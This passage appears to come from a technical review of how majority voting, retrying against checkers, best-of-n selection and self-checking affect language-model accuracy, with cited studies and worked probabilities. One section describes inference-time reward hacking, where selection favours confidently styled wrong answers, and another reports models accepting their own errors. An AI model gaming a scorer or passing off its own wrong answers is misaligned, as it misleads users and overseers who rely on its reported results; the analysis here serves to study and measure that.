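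Across all four tests, the plurality answer changed between the two temperatures in only 2.9% of 1,575 combinations of model and question. This shows that a vote of 25 samples usually finds a stable modal answer, and that this answer was nearly always the same at both temperatures. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues take the result as evidence that temperature does not make errors independent, but a vote of 25 removes most random variation whatever the correlation. If a model had an 80% chance of success on every yes-or-no question, so that ρ was 0, two votes of 25 would have different winners less than 0.1% of the time.

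Errors on mathematics problems can concentrate on a single wrong answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues drew 200 samples for each of 128 MATH problems and 128 AIME problems. Depending on the model, the most common answer was wrong on 4% to 26% of the MATH problems and 4% to 76% of the AIME problems. On those problems, the most common wrong answer made up 65% to 87% of all wrong responses for MATH and 20% to 63% for AIME. Part of this concentration comes from selecting problems where the vote failed, since a wrong answer can win only if enough samples agree on it. These shares exclude problems the vote got right, where wrong answers may have been more scattered.

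### Why voting helps on some tasks

Majority voting can improve accuracy in mathematics without a checker. In the tests on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME, the vote only counted matching answers, and researchers used the answer key afterwards to measure accuracy. Voting raised accuracy by 9 points on AIME and 18 on MATH-500. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the success of repeated sampling in mathematics to the availability of checkers, which can filter out wrong answers. This explains why retrying with a checker works, but not why voting improved accuracy in these tests.

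Whether a majority vote helps or entrenches an error depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. A model solving a long mathematics problem can use the right method and still make a mistake at one of many steps. Different mistakes often lead to different numbers, so the correct answer can be the most common even when most attempts are wrong. When there are only two options, all wrong attempts give the same answer, so the correct answer needs more than half of the votes.

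The prompts also left little room for errors that appear in only some samples. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked for "just YES or NO" in their direct votes, and the main test by Li and Hai asked only for a verdict. When Li and Hai let five models reason through fact-checking questions first, their estimate of the correlation between repeated verdicts fell from 1.00 to 0.80. Their measure assumes a hidden continuous score behind each verdict, so its values can't be compared with ρ. The 0.80 estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 0.98, but it suggests that reasoning made the verdicts less repetitive.

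Voting can improve accuracy even when a question has few possible answers. Komiyama and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B kept improving between 10 and 100 votes on the four-option questions in GPQA. Voting helps only when a model favors the right answer but does not always give it. The models' forecasts were no better than chance, and on the exam questions the models favored wrong answers, so neither task met this condition.

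A developer can check whether voting helps a particular system by drawing the intended number of votes on questions with known answers and comparing the accuracy of the majority answer with that of single attempts. The test questions need to resemble those the system will receive, because a change in their difficulty can turn a gain into a loss. For the model in the mixture at the start of this section, a vote over unlimited samples lowers accuracy by 10 points when 60% of questions are easy, leaves it unchanged when 80% are easy, and raises it from 85% to 90% when 90% are easy.

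## Retrying until a check passes

A majority vote returns the correct answer only if that answer is more common than every wrong one. With a sound checker, one that accepts only correct answers, a single correct attempt is enough. On a question with a success rate θ of 0.01, most votes would go to wrong answers, but retrying with such a checker has a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts and a 99% chance within about 460.

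A sound checker may reject some correct answers. If it accepts a correct answer half the time, each attempt succeeds with probability θ/2, so the system needs about twice as many attempts. For this reason, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) treat such rejections as a lesser problem than accepting wrong answers, unless the checker rejects every correct answer to some question (*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*).

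Rejecting correct answers does more harm when there are few attempts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed public records of a coding agent that repaired 32.5% of software issues in a single run. The rate fell to 25.1% when repairs were returned only if a language model scored them at 0.5 or more, because this filter discarded correct repairs and the agent had no second attempt.

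### How far coverage rises

In 2024, Brown and colleagues measured how coverage grows with the number of attempts. SWE-bench Lite contains real software issues from GitHub, and CodeContests contains competitive programming problems. The last column of the table gives 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, the coverage that n attempts would reach if every question had the same success rate s.

| Task and model | One attempt | Many attempts | Equal success rates |
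|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) | nearly 100% |
| CodeContests, Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) | about 86% |
| MATH, Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) | nearly 100% |

The gains let weak models overtake stronger ones. The best system at the time solved 43% of the SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt per issue. Retrying could also be cheaper. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39.

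These figures show what a system could achieve with the benchmark's own checker. On the programming tasks, the same tests were used to check programs and to measure success, so a faulty program that passed them counted as correct. On MATH, the checker was the answer key, which a deployed system would not have. A model as small as Pythia-160M may also have guessed some of the final answers.

### Why unsolved questions disappear slowly

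If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability θ, the probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − θ)ⁿ, which falls exponentially with n. At θ = 0.1, every 22 extra attempts cut it by a factor of about ten. But Brown and colleagues found that the share of a whole benchmark left unsolved often declined roughly as a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts cuts that share by a constant factor.

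In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained how both patterns can hold. They confirmed that the failure rate on individual MATH problems falls exponentially, then showed that the average follows a power law if enough problems have success rates close to zero. The failure rates on these hardest problems also fall exponentially, but so slowly that they dominate the average.

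The beta model gives a short derivation. After n failures, the next attempt succeeds with probability α/(α + β + n), which is about α/n when n is large. Each new attempt therefore removes a fraction of about α/n of the questions still unsolved. Adding these fractions over many attempts gives roughly α log n, so the logarithm of the unsolved share falls by that amount and the share itself is proportional to n^(−α). With its constant, the result is

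share unsolved ≈ (Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)) × n^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. In the earlier example with a 10% failure rate and a ρ of 0.5, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, so the share is about 0.105 × n^(−0.9). Going from 10 to 100 attempts therefore cuts it by a factor of about eight. If every question had a success rate of 0.1, the same increase would cut the unsolved share from 35% to 0.003%.

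The exponent depends only on α, which determines how many questions have success rates near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that the unsolved share falls as n^(−b) if the density of θ near zero is proportional to θ^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only if it is. After n attempts, most of the remaining questions have success rates below about 1/n, so the decline depends on how many questions are in that range.

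In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) fitted the beta model to the coverage curves from Brown and colleagues and found exponents of around 0.35. At that value, making ten times as many attempts divides the unsolved share by only about 2.2.

A slow decline also makes it inefficient to retry each question until it passes. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) show that the average number of attempts per solved question is infinite when the exponent is below 1. This holds even in the example above, where 90% of first attempts succeed, because a few questions need enormous numbers of attempts. When a system has many questions and a fixed budget, Meir and colleagues recommend trying each question once and sending failures to the back of the queue. They prove that no other way of allocating independent attempts solves more questions on average.

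### Questions that no retry solves

Under the beta model, every question has some chance of success, however small. A real language model may have no chance on some questions, for instance because it never learned a fact the answer depends on. Levi allows for this by multiplying the coverage formula by a maximum below 1.

Suppose that a model can never solve 100 of 10,000 questions and that the others follow the beta example. About 230 questions remain unsolved after ten attempts, 116 after 100 and 102 after 1,000. The impossible questions barely change the results of the first ten attempts, but after 100 attempts only about 16 of the unsolved questions can still be solved.

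Repeated failure cannot prove that θ is exactly zero. When θ = 0.14, 20 attempts in a row still fail about 5% of the time. According to Iyengar, Llama-3-8B almost never solves 44 of the 128 MATH problems that Brown and colleagues used. With ten attempts per problem, its coverage is 61%, but it would be 96% if all the problems were equally hard. With 10,000 attempts, it solved all but two of the problems at least once, so nearly all of those 44 were extremely hard for it but not impossible.

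Brown and colleagues tested eight Pythia models on CodeContests, and none solved a single problem, even with 10,000 attempts. They suggest that Pythia was trained on less code than the other models. A working program also needs many correct tokens in sequence, so a model is much less likely to produce one by luck than to guess a correct number.

### When the checker accepts wrong answers

Most checkers sometimes accept a wrong answer, and a system that retries until something passes gives them repeated chances to do so. Take a question with θ = 0.01 and a checker that accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. In each attempt, the checker accepts a correct answer with probability 0.01 and a wrong one with probability 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. The first accepted answer is therefore correct with probability

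0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0495) = 0.168

More retries make it more likely that the checker will accept something, but this probability stays at about 17%. Iyengar gives the general formula. If the checker accepts correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, an attempt passes with probability r = tθ + f(1 − θ), and a system that allows n attempts returns a correct answer with probability

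(tθ / r) × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ)

The first factor is the checker's precision on that question, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Retrying cannot raise the chance of ending with a correct answer above this share. The table applies the formula to the example.

| Attempts allowed | Correct answer returned | Wrong answer returned | Nothing accepted | Correct with a sound checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
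| 1 | 1% | 5% | 94% | 1% |
| 10 | 8% | 38% | 54% | 10% |
| 50 | 16% | 79% | 5% | 39% |
| 100 | 17% | 83% | under 1% | 63% |
| No limit | 17% | 83% | 0% | 100% |

The same checker works well on easier questions. If θ is 0.5, 95% of accepted answers are correct. To reach 95% at θ = 0.01, the checker could accept only about one in 1,900 wrong answers. At θ = 0, every accepted answer is wrong, and a checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers will accept one within 50 attempts 92% of the time.

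Retrying makes this worse because the remaining questions are the hard ones. Applying the 5% checker to the beta example gives the following error rates.

| Attempt that the checker first accepts | Share of these answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0.6% |
| 2nd | 5.8% |
| 3rd | 10.4% |
| 5th | 18.6% |
| 10th | 33.6% |

With one attempt, this system returns a wrong answer to 0.5% of questions and no answer to 9.5%. With up to ten attempts, it returns a wrong answer to 1.5% and no answer to 0.8%. The total failure rate falls from 10% to 2.3%, but undetected errors triple. A risk model has to count the two kinds of failure separately if a wrong answer does more damage than a missing one.

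### Programs that pass weak tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks with few unit tests per task. They used the original tests as the checker and much larger sets of tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to decide whether an accepted program was correct. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

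Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. Even with unlimited retries against the original tests, several models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. Accepted programs also became less reliable as the number of attempts rose. According to Stroebl and colleagues, this happened because the models solved easy tasks within a few attempts, while faulty programs were more likely to pass on hard ones. Unclear instructions may explain some of the measured errors, since the tasks often do not specify how a program should handle unusual inputs such as an empty list.

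They then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted faulty program a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in their main comparison, even though extra attempts carried no penalty. The beta example with the 5% checker happens to give a limit of five. An answer accepted on the fifth attempt is right about 4.4 times as often as it is wrong, so that attempt is worth making. On the sixth attempt the ratio would be 3.5, which is below 4, so the system should stop after five rejected answers and report a failure.

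Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models have a larger share of wrong programs among those that pass. Iyengar later found that a wrong program is more likely to pass the HumanEval tests if it comes from a stronger model, with the rate rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. For example, if a weak model is right 20% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass, 17% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, only 3% of its accepted programs are wrong.

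A strong model's few remaining errors are probably subtler and harder for a fixed set of tests to catch, so a developer who switches to a better model can't assume that the checker's measured error rate still applies.

### Random and repeated checker errors

The 17% figure assumes that the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers on this particular question. If the rate varies between questions but still averages 5%, the results can be very different. The next table shows how often unlimited retries would return a correct answer to questions with θ = 0.01 when an answer must pass one check and when it must pass three.

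| How the checker errs | One check | Three checks |
|---|---|---|
| Each check of a wrong answer has a 5% chance of passing it | 17% | 99% |
| On every question, 5% of wrong attempts contain an error that always passes | 17% | 17% |
| On 5% of questions, every wrong answer always passes | 95% | 95% |

Repeating the check removes random errors, because a wrong answer would have to pass by chance three times. It doesn't help when the checker makes the same mistake about the same answer every time. Unit tests usually repeat their mistakes because they run the same inputs each time. In the last row, retries work perfectly on 95% of the questions and almost never on the rest, so the overall result is good even though repeating the check doesn't help.

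Language models used as checkers make both random and repeated errors. Iyengar examined records of eight models judging answers to MATH-500 problems. For a third of the 11,015 wrong answers, at least six of the eight models accepted the same wrong answer. If the models had erred independently at their average rate, this would have happened for only about 15%. Replacing a single verdict with the majority of nine verdicts from randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. The extra verdicts hardly changed final accuracy.

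On the science questions in GPQA, the same procedure reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. With 64 candidate answers, nine verdicts raised final accuracy by 4.8 points. Iyengar shows that extra verdicts lower a checker's precision on a question when they increase acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptance of correct ones.

More tests may not help if they all share the same misunderstanding. *Verification Trap* (2026) gave a model a false premise about a task, then had it write tests for programs. On one set of tasks, increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 did not change how often the system failed to select a correct program when one was available. On the other set, it lowered that rate by only 2.6 points.

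### Picking the highest score

Best-of-n selection with a reward model always returns an answer, because it picks the highest-scoring one instead of waiting for one to pass. In the MATH experiments by Brown and colleagues, Llama-3-8B's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest accuracy gain from voting or reward models was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

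Drawing more answers can reduce accuracy. Suppose a model answers correctly 20% of the time, and a scorer ranks correct answers above almost all wrong ones. But one answer in 1,000 is wrong and still gets the highest score, perhaps because of its confident style. The selected answer is correct 20% of the time with one attempt, 88% with ten and 97% with 30. Accuracy then drops to 90% with 100 attempts and 37% with 1,000, because larger batches are more likely to contain one of these high-scoring wrong answers.

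This is called over-optimisation or reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. The paper defines a "hacking threshold", beyond which stronger selection lowers the true quality of the chosen answer. Quality can instead rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall before it rises, depending on how the scorer's errors relate to true quality.

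*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that with standard best-of-n selection, accuracy on reasoning tasks rose and then fell as n grew, but that it kept improving when a pessimistic correction was applied to the scores. Another remedy is to combine several scorers, which reduces over-optimisation in some settings, according to *Whether or Where?* (2026).

The best-known recent system of this kind is Weaver, described in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026). Weaver combines reward models and language models acting as judges, and gives more weight to the checkers it estimates to be more accurate. It bases these estimates on how often the checkers agree and on how often answers are correct, which it estimates from labels for about 1% of the questions.

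Suppose half of all answers are correct and two equally good checkers make independent errors. If each is right 80% of the time, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of answers, so observing 68% agreement implies 80% accuracy. If the checkers instead agree because both prefer long answers, this method will overestimate their accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues explicitly assume that, once it is known whether an answer is correct, one checker's verdict carries no information about another's. The MATH-500 judges violate this assumption, since most of them accepted the same wrong answers.

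Weaver still did well in its own tests, averaging 87.7% accuracy on reasoning and mathematics tasks with answers from Llama 3.3 70B. That was close to the accuracy of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Iyengar got more mixed results using Weaver's published scores. On MATH-500, the highest-scoring answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers selected by judges. On GPQA, it was correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge's verdict. A combined scorer that does well in one subject therefore needs a separate test in another.

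### Models that check their own answers

When no test or proof checker exists, developers often ask the model itself whether its answer is right. This works only if the model can recognise its own errors. A model can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in, which is easier than solving the equation, but checking an answer about what an X-ray shows means reading the X-ray again.

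*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems. It measured the benefit of a checker by subtracting the solver's accuracy from the checker's precision. Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from a checker in the same family, and most from one in a different family. Stronger solvers were more likely than weaker ones to accept their own wrong answers. Overall, checking helped most on mathematical and logical tasks.

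Self-checking may bring small gains because of shared blind spots, or because the model has already checked its work before answering. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. A reasoning model that has already corrected the errors it can recognise would gain little from a second check.

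Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the shared blind spot more directly in *Verification Mirage*, using medical images. Six open models with up to 8 billion parameters answered questions from five datasets, then judged the answers in a fresh conversation. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. All six were also more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, even though the prompt did not reveal which model had written each answer. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were, Jin and colleagues found that the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors. A checker that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

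A model might accept its own answer because seeing the answer makes it seem plausible. Jin and colleagues tested this by having the models solve the questions again without seeing the original answer. In 79.0% of cases where the first answer was wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. Hiding the answer therefore left most of the problem in place, as we would expect if both attempts shared a blind spot.

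*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes earlier findings by Tsui that language models can correct an error attributed to a user or tool but often fail to correct the same error in their own output. Starting a fresh conversation should reduce this effect, but the medical models still favoured their own errors even then.

Results for larger models are mixed. *Hard2Verify* (2025) asked three leading models to check each step of difficult mathematical solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of errors in its own solutions than in those by GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 marked most steps as correct regardless of which model had written them. All three found Claude's errors easiest to catch, so detection depended on how difficult the error was as well as on which model made it.

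A checker can be right most of the time and still make the final answers worse. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and correctly judges 70% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. It will flag 14 of its 20 errors but also 24 correct answers. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that most models judged their own answers with 60% to 80% accuracy, yet revisions based on those judgments broke more answers than they fixed. In the disaster-planning study, Chen and colleagues added a language-model checker that knew what each tool did. It corrected 90 wrong choices made by voting but overturned 175 correct ones.

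A lenient self-checker also prevents retries that might have helped. If it accepts 71% of wrong answers, 71% of first-attempt errors are never retried. Jin and colleagues tested five rounds of self-checking and revision. On every dataset, at least two thirds of initially wrong answers were still wrong and accepted at the end, and at most 5.9% had become correct.

A narrower check did better than asking the model whether an answer was right. Jin and colleagues had the model identify a visible detail that would distinguish the answer from an alternative, then had a fresh copy of the model look for that detail without seeing either answer. Among answers the ordinary self-check had accepted, this withdrew approval from 23.9% of the wrong ones and 12.1% of the correct ones.

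## Making attempts less alike

A checker can accept a correct answer only if some attempt produced one, so developers also try to make the attempts differ. They can raise the temperature, change the prompt, supply new information or switch to another model. A change that lowers the correlation can also make each attempt less accurate, which may make the final result worse.

### Raising the temperature

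Liu tested Llama 3.1-8B at three temperatures on QQP, where the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing. The last two columns of the table follow from Liu's figures.

| Temperature | One attempt right | ρ | Gain from five votes | Five votes right | Two attempts both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 65.3% | 0.87 | −0.06 points | 65.3% | 31.7% |
| 1.0 | 62.2% | 0.43 | +1.92 points | 64.1% | 24.4% |
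| 2.0 | 60.2% | 0.23 | +2.57 points | 62.7% | 21.4% |

Voting raised accuracy most at the highest temperature, but only because single attempts had become less accurate. One attempt at a temperature of 0.2 was right more often than a vote of five at 2.0. In five of Liu's six combinations of model and test, a vote of five was less accurate at 2.0 than at 0.2, though for Qwen the difference was at most 0.2 points. In the sixth, Phi-4-mini on QQP, it was about 0.7 points more accurate at 2.0.

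The softmax formula explains this pattern for answers that depend on a single token. With two options, the odds of one over the other change with temperature as follows:

odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

If a model gives an answer 90% of the time at a temperature of 1, the odds in favour of that answer are 9 to 1. They fall to 3 to 1, or 75%, at a temperature of 2, and rise above 50,000 to 1 at 0.2. The most likely answer stays the same, whether it is right or wrong, so a vote over unlimited samples would return it at every temperature. Greedy decoding would return it in a single attempt. Voting at higher temperatures therefore only recovers accuracy lost by raising the temperature.

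This argument does not apply to long written solutions. Many different chains of reasoning can lead to the same final answer, and the most common final answer may not be the one that greedy decoding reaches, in which case voting can do better.

With a flawless checker, the higher temperature looks better, because Llama's first two attempts are both wrong on 21.4% of questions at 2.0, compared with 31.7% at 0.2. Retrying is unnecessary for yes-or-no questions, since a rejected answer reveals the correct one, but the same trade-off applies to tasks with many possible answers. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, raising its success rate to 25% cuts the chance of three failures from 73% to 42%. A majority vote would probably still return a wrong answer if the model made the same mistake whenever it failed. The best temperature for retrying against a checker can therefore be too high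 for voting.

Nitarach found no clear effect of temperature on harder mathematics problems from AIMO 3, the third round of an olympiad-level competition for AI systems. The system voted over eight attempts at each of 50 problems. At a temperature of 1.0, it solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. It solved 38 at 0.5, 40 at 0.8 and 37 at 1.2, but there was only one run at each of these temperatures, so the differences from the average at 1.0 could be due to chance.

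### Giving voters different strategies

Nitarach entered AIMO 3 with the idea that attempts would make different mistakes if they followed different strategies. In the standard prompt, Nitarach asked the model, gpt-oss-120b, to explore, plan and verify step by step. The three alternatives were to start with small cases, to work backwards from the constraints, and to classify the problem and apply a standard technique.

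| Eight attempts per problem | Problems solved, of 50 |
|---|---|
| All standard | 39.3 (mean of 21 runs) |
| Five standard, one of each alternative | 40 |
| Three standard, two small cases, two backwards, one classify | 40 |
| Two of each | 38 |
| All small cases | 37 |
| All backwards | 39 |
| All classify | 36 |

Nitarach concludes that performance falls steadily as the strategies become more diverse. The scores of 40, 40 and 38 do not establish a decline, because a single run would have to differ from the standard average by about 3.5 problems to exceed the usual variation. They do rule out a large improvement. A single run can easily mislead. When another prompt told the model to write code first, the model solved 41 problems on the first run, then 38 and 34.

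One of Nitarach's explanations is that random sampling had already removed the correlation between attempts, but the formula behind this claim gives a negative value for any model. Nitarach also tried the equal mix at a temperature of 0.5, where attempts vary less and different prompts should help more. The mix solved 36 problems, and the standard prompt solved 38 at the same temperature. This is slight evidence against a benefit from mixing, but again each was run only once.

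The evidence better supports the other explanation, that the alternative prompts were weaker. All three scored lower on average than the standard prompt, as did the code-first prompt and one that asked for equations first. If mixing only averaged the four strategies, the equal mix would solve 37.8 problems, and it solved 38. Changing the model mattered far more than changing the prompt. With the same number of attempts, the smaller gpt-oss-20b solved 31 problems on average.

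A weaker prompt can still be useful if it fails on different questions. Suppose the standard prompt fails 10% of the time with a ρ of 0.5, so two attempts with it both fail on 5.5% of questions. An alternative fails 15% of the time, also with a ρ of 0.5. The variances of the two failure rates are 0.045 and 0.06375, and by Littlewood and Miller's formula, one attempt with each prompt leaves this share of questions unsolved:

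0.10 × 0.15 + r × √(0.045 × 0.06375) = 0.015 + 0.0536r

Here r is the correlation between the two prompts' failure rates across questions. The mixed pair does better than two standard attempts if r is below about 0.75, even though the second prompt fails 50% more often than the standard one. This calculation assumes a flawless checker. In a vote, a weaker prompt also adds wrong answers on questions that the standard prompt would have got right.

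### Rewording the question on every call

Rewording the question produced a large voting gain in one of Liu's experiments. Phi-4-mini answered QNLI questions at a temperature of 2. For each call, a program picked one of eight wordings, with probability 9/16 for the plain wording and 1/16 for each of the other seven. Some wordings negated the question, so Liu reversed those answers before counting votes.

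With reworded questions, single attempts were right 76.5% of the time and votes of three 81.2%, a gain of 4.65 points (95% interval 3.4 to 5.9). The correlation was also low (ρ = 0.25). But when Liu asked the plain question once on the same examples, the model was right 84.3% of the time, so rewording had lowered accuracy by almost 8 points and voting recovered fewer than 5 of them.

The result is therefore consistent with AIMO 3. Liu compared voting with single attempts that also used random wordings, while Nitarach compared mixed prompts with the best available prompt. Neither experiment improved on the standard prompt. A developer who changes the prompt and then tests only whether voting helps could adopt a system worse than the original.

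### Supplying new information

Giving a model a document, a tool result or an error message can change its success rate θ on a question, while drawing another sample does not. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without internet access and found several questions that nearly all of them missed. Two asked about a government resolution whose text was not in the prompt. No model answered the first correctly, and one answered the second. Another question depended on a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling, which they believe is too recent for the models' training data. More samples would hardly help on such questions, but supplying the missing text might. The researchers recommend giving models authoritative sources, though they did not test this.

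A retry that adds missing information can solve many more tasks than a plain retry, even when missing information causes only some failures. Suppose that, out of 1,000 tasks, a model always fails 50 because it lacks a document and fails another 100 half the time. The first attempt leaves about 100 tasks unsolved, and a plain retry leaves about 75. If the retry includes a search that finds the right document for 80% of the 50 tasks, and the model then solves them, about 35 remain.

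A plain retry doesn't use the fact that the first answer was wrong. On QQP at a temperature of 0.2, Llama would repeat a wrong answer 92% of the time, although a system told of the rejection could switch to the other option. With four options, a rejection leaves three. An error message can narrow the possibilities further by showing which line of a program failed. The benefit depends on the model using the message, since an agent may repeat a failed attempt even when it can see it. Self-criticism helps less than an error message because it can share the blind spot that caused the mistake.

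### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Switching to another model changes the training data and parameters as well as the random numbers. Two published figures seem to disagree about how much this helps. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error (the same wrong answer in every sample), Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

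Kim and colleagues used answers from two public leaderboards, covering 71 models on Stanford's HELM and 349 on HuggingFace's. All the questions were multiple choice, whereas the models in Tan's study wrote their own answers.

| Source | Questions counted | What counts as a match | Matches | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | All of Qwen's self-consistent errors | Llama gives the same wrong answer in every sample | 9.6% | Close to 0 |
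| Kim and colleagues, HELM | Questions both models got wrong | Same wrong option | 60% | 33% |
| Kim and colleagues, HuggingFace | Questions both models got wrong | Same wrong option | 42% | 13% |

The different definitions could account for the whole gap. Suppose Llama gets 40% of the questions in Tan's test wrong, gives Qwen's wrong answer in 60% of those cases, and repeats it in every sample in 40% of the matches. The overlap by Tan's definition would be 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 9.6%. The two 40% figures are invented, but they show that one pair of models could produce both results. A designer with a flawless checker would need to know how often Llama also fails, which is 40% here. Neither published figure gives that rate, and Tan's comes from a single pair of models.

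Part of the 60% agreement is chance, because HELM's questions have only three wrong options. If two models share a misconception on some questions and choose randomly among the wrong options on the rest, the misconceptions would account for 40% of their joint errors on HELM and 34% on HuggingFace. Wrong answers from the same model match more often. In Althoubi's tests on MMLU-Pro, which supplies HuggingFace's questions, Qwen3-32B's wrong answers matched 59% to 77% of the time. Different models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time on average, so switching models probably makes errors less alike without making them independent.

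### Why better models overlap more

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on errors, and so did more accurate models. In the statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74%. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that accounts for the probability a model gives each option.

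Different models may give the same wrong answer because they share a misconception or because the answer key is faulty. Some models sold under different names may also be related. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

In one experiment, Li and Hai measured the correlation between the hidden scores behind the verdicts. It averaged 0.84 for repeated verdicts by one model, with a median of 1.00, and about 0.59 for open models from different families. If every model has an error rate of 20%, these averages correspond to a ρ of about 0.60 and 0.36, respectively. After one error, a second verdict would then be wrong about 68% of the time if it came from the same model and about half the time if it came from a model in another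 family, compared with 20% if errors were independent.

Adding more models cannot remove the shared part. In Li and Hai's simplest model, where all voters have accuracy p and hidden correlation r, the error rate of an unlimited vote is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √r)

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.59, the error rate falls from 20% to about 14% and no further. The limit may be higher for the strongest models. For eight leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the hidden correlation on false factual claims was 0.90 when they gave direct verdicts. It was 0.84 when they reasoned first, a difference small enough to be chance.

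In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) similarly found that nine models acting as judges were worth about two independent votes. An average correlation of 0.44 gives that effective sample size, since 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) is 2.0. This doesn't contradict Tan's 9.6%, because if judges choose between two verdicts, any two that are wrong must agree, whatever their reasons. As with repeated attempts, an effective number of two doesn't mean that the other seven votes are useless.

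### When a mixed vote beats its best member

In the Colombian law test, Manrique and colleagues took a majority vote of all 15 models on 305 questions with four options each. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right 90.5% of the time. Correlated errors were part of the reason. The models averaged 74.6%, and a majority of 15 independent voters with that accuracy would be right about 98% of the time. Another reason was that the vote gave weak models as much weight as strong ones. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would have been a reasonable choice for someone who didn't know which model was best.

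Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the models collectively know the answers. This is weak evidence for that claim, because 15 random guesses at a four-option question include the correct one 98.7% of the time. They also found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, but chance affects this figure too. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, it is automatically 100% when only one model fails, and random choices would average 67% when two fail.

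*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share was spread roughly evenly from 23% to 100% across the questions, so all the models chose the same wrong answer on some questions but varied about as much as random choices would on others.

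Simulations by Liu show the same trade-off as rewording. Liu combined recorded answers from several models, choosing one at random for each vote, and looked for the mixture with the largest gain. On QQP, the pair that gained the most was Llama at a temperature of 2 with Qwen at 0.2. Five votes raised the pair's accuracy from 72.7% to 77.9%, but a single answer from Qwen was right 81.2% of the time.

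A second model can be more useful for spotting errors than for voting. Tan and colleagues supplemented their trained classifier with another that used a second model's internal activity as that model read the same answer. This raised the average score on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing, and scores improved in all eight combinations of model and question set. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from another family helped slightly more than a small one from the same family, but a larger model helped more than either.

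### What independently written programs showed

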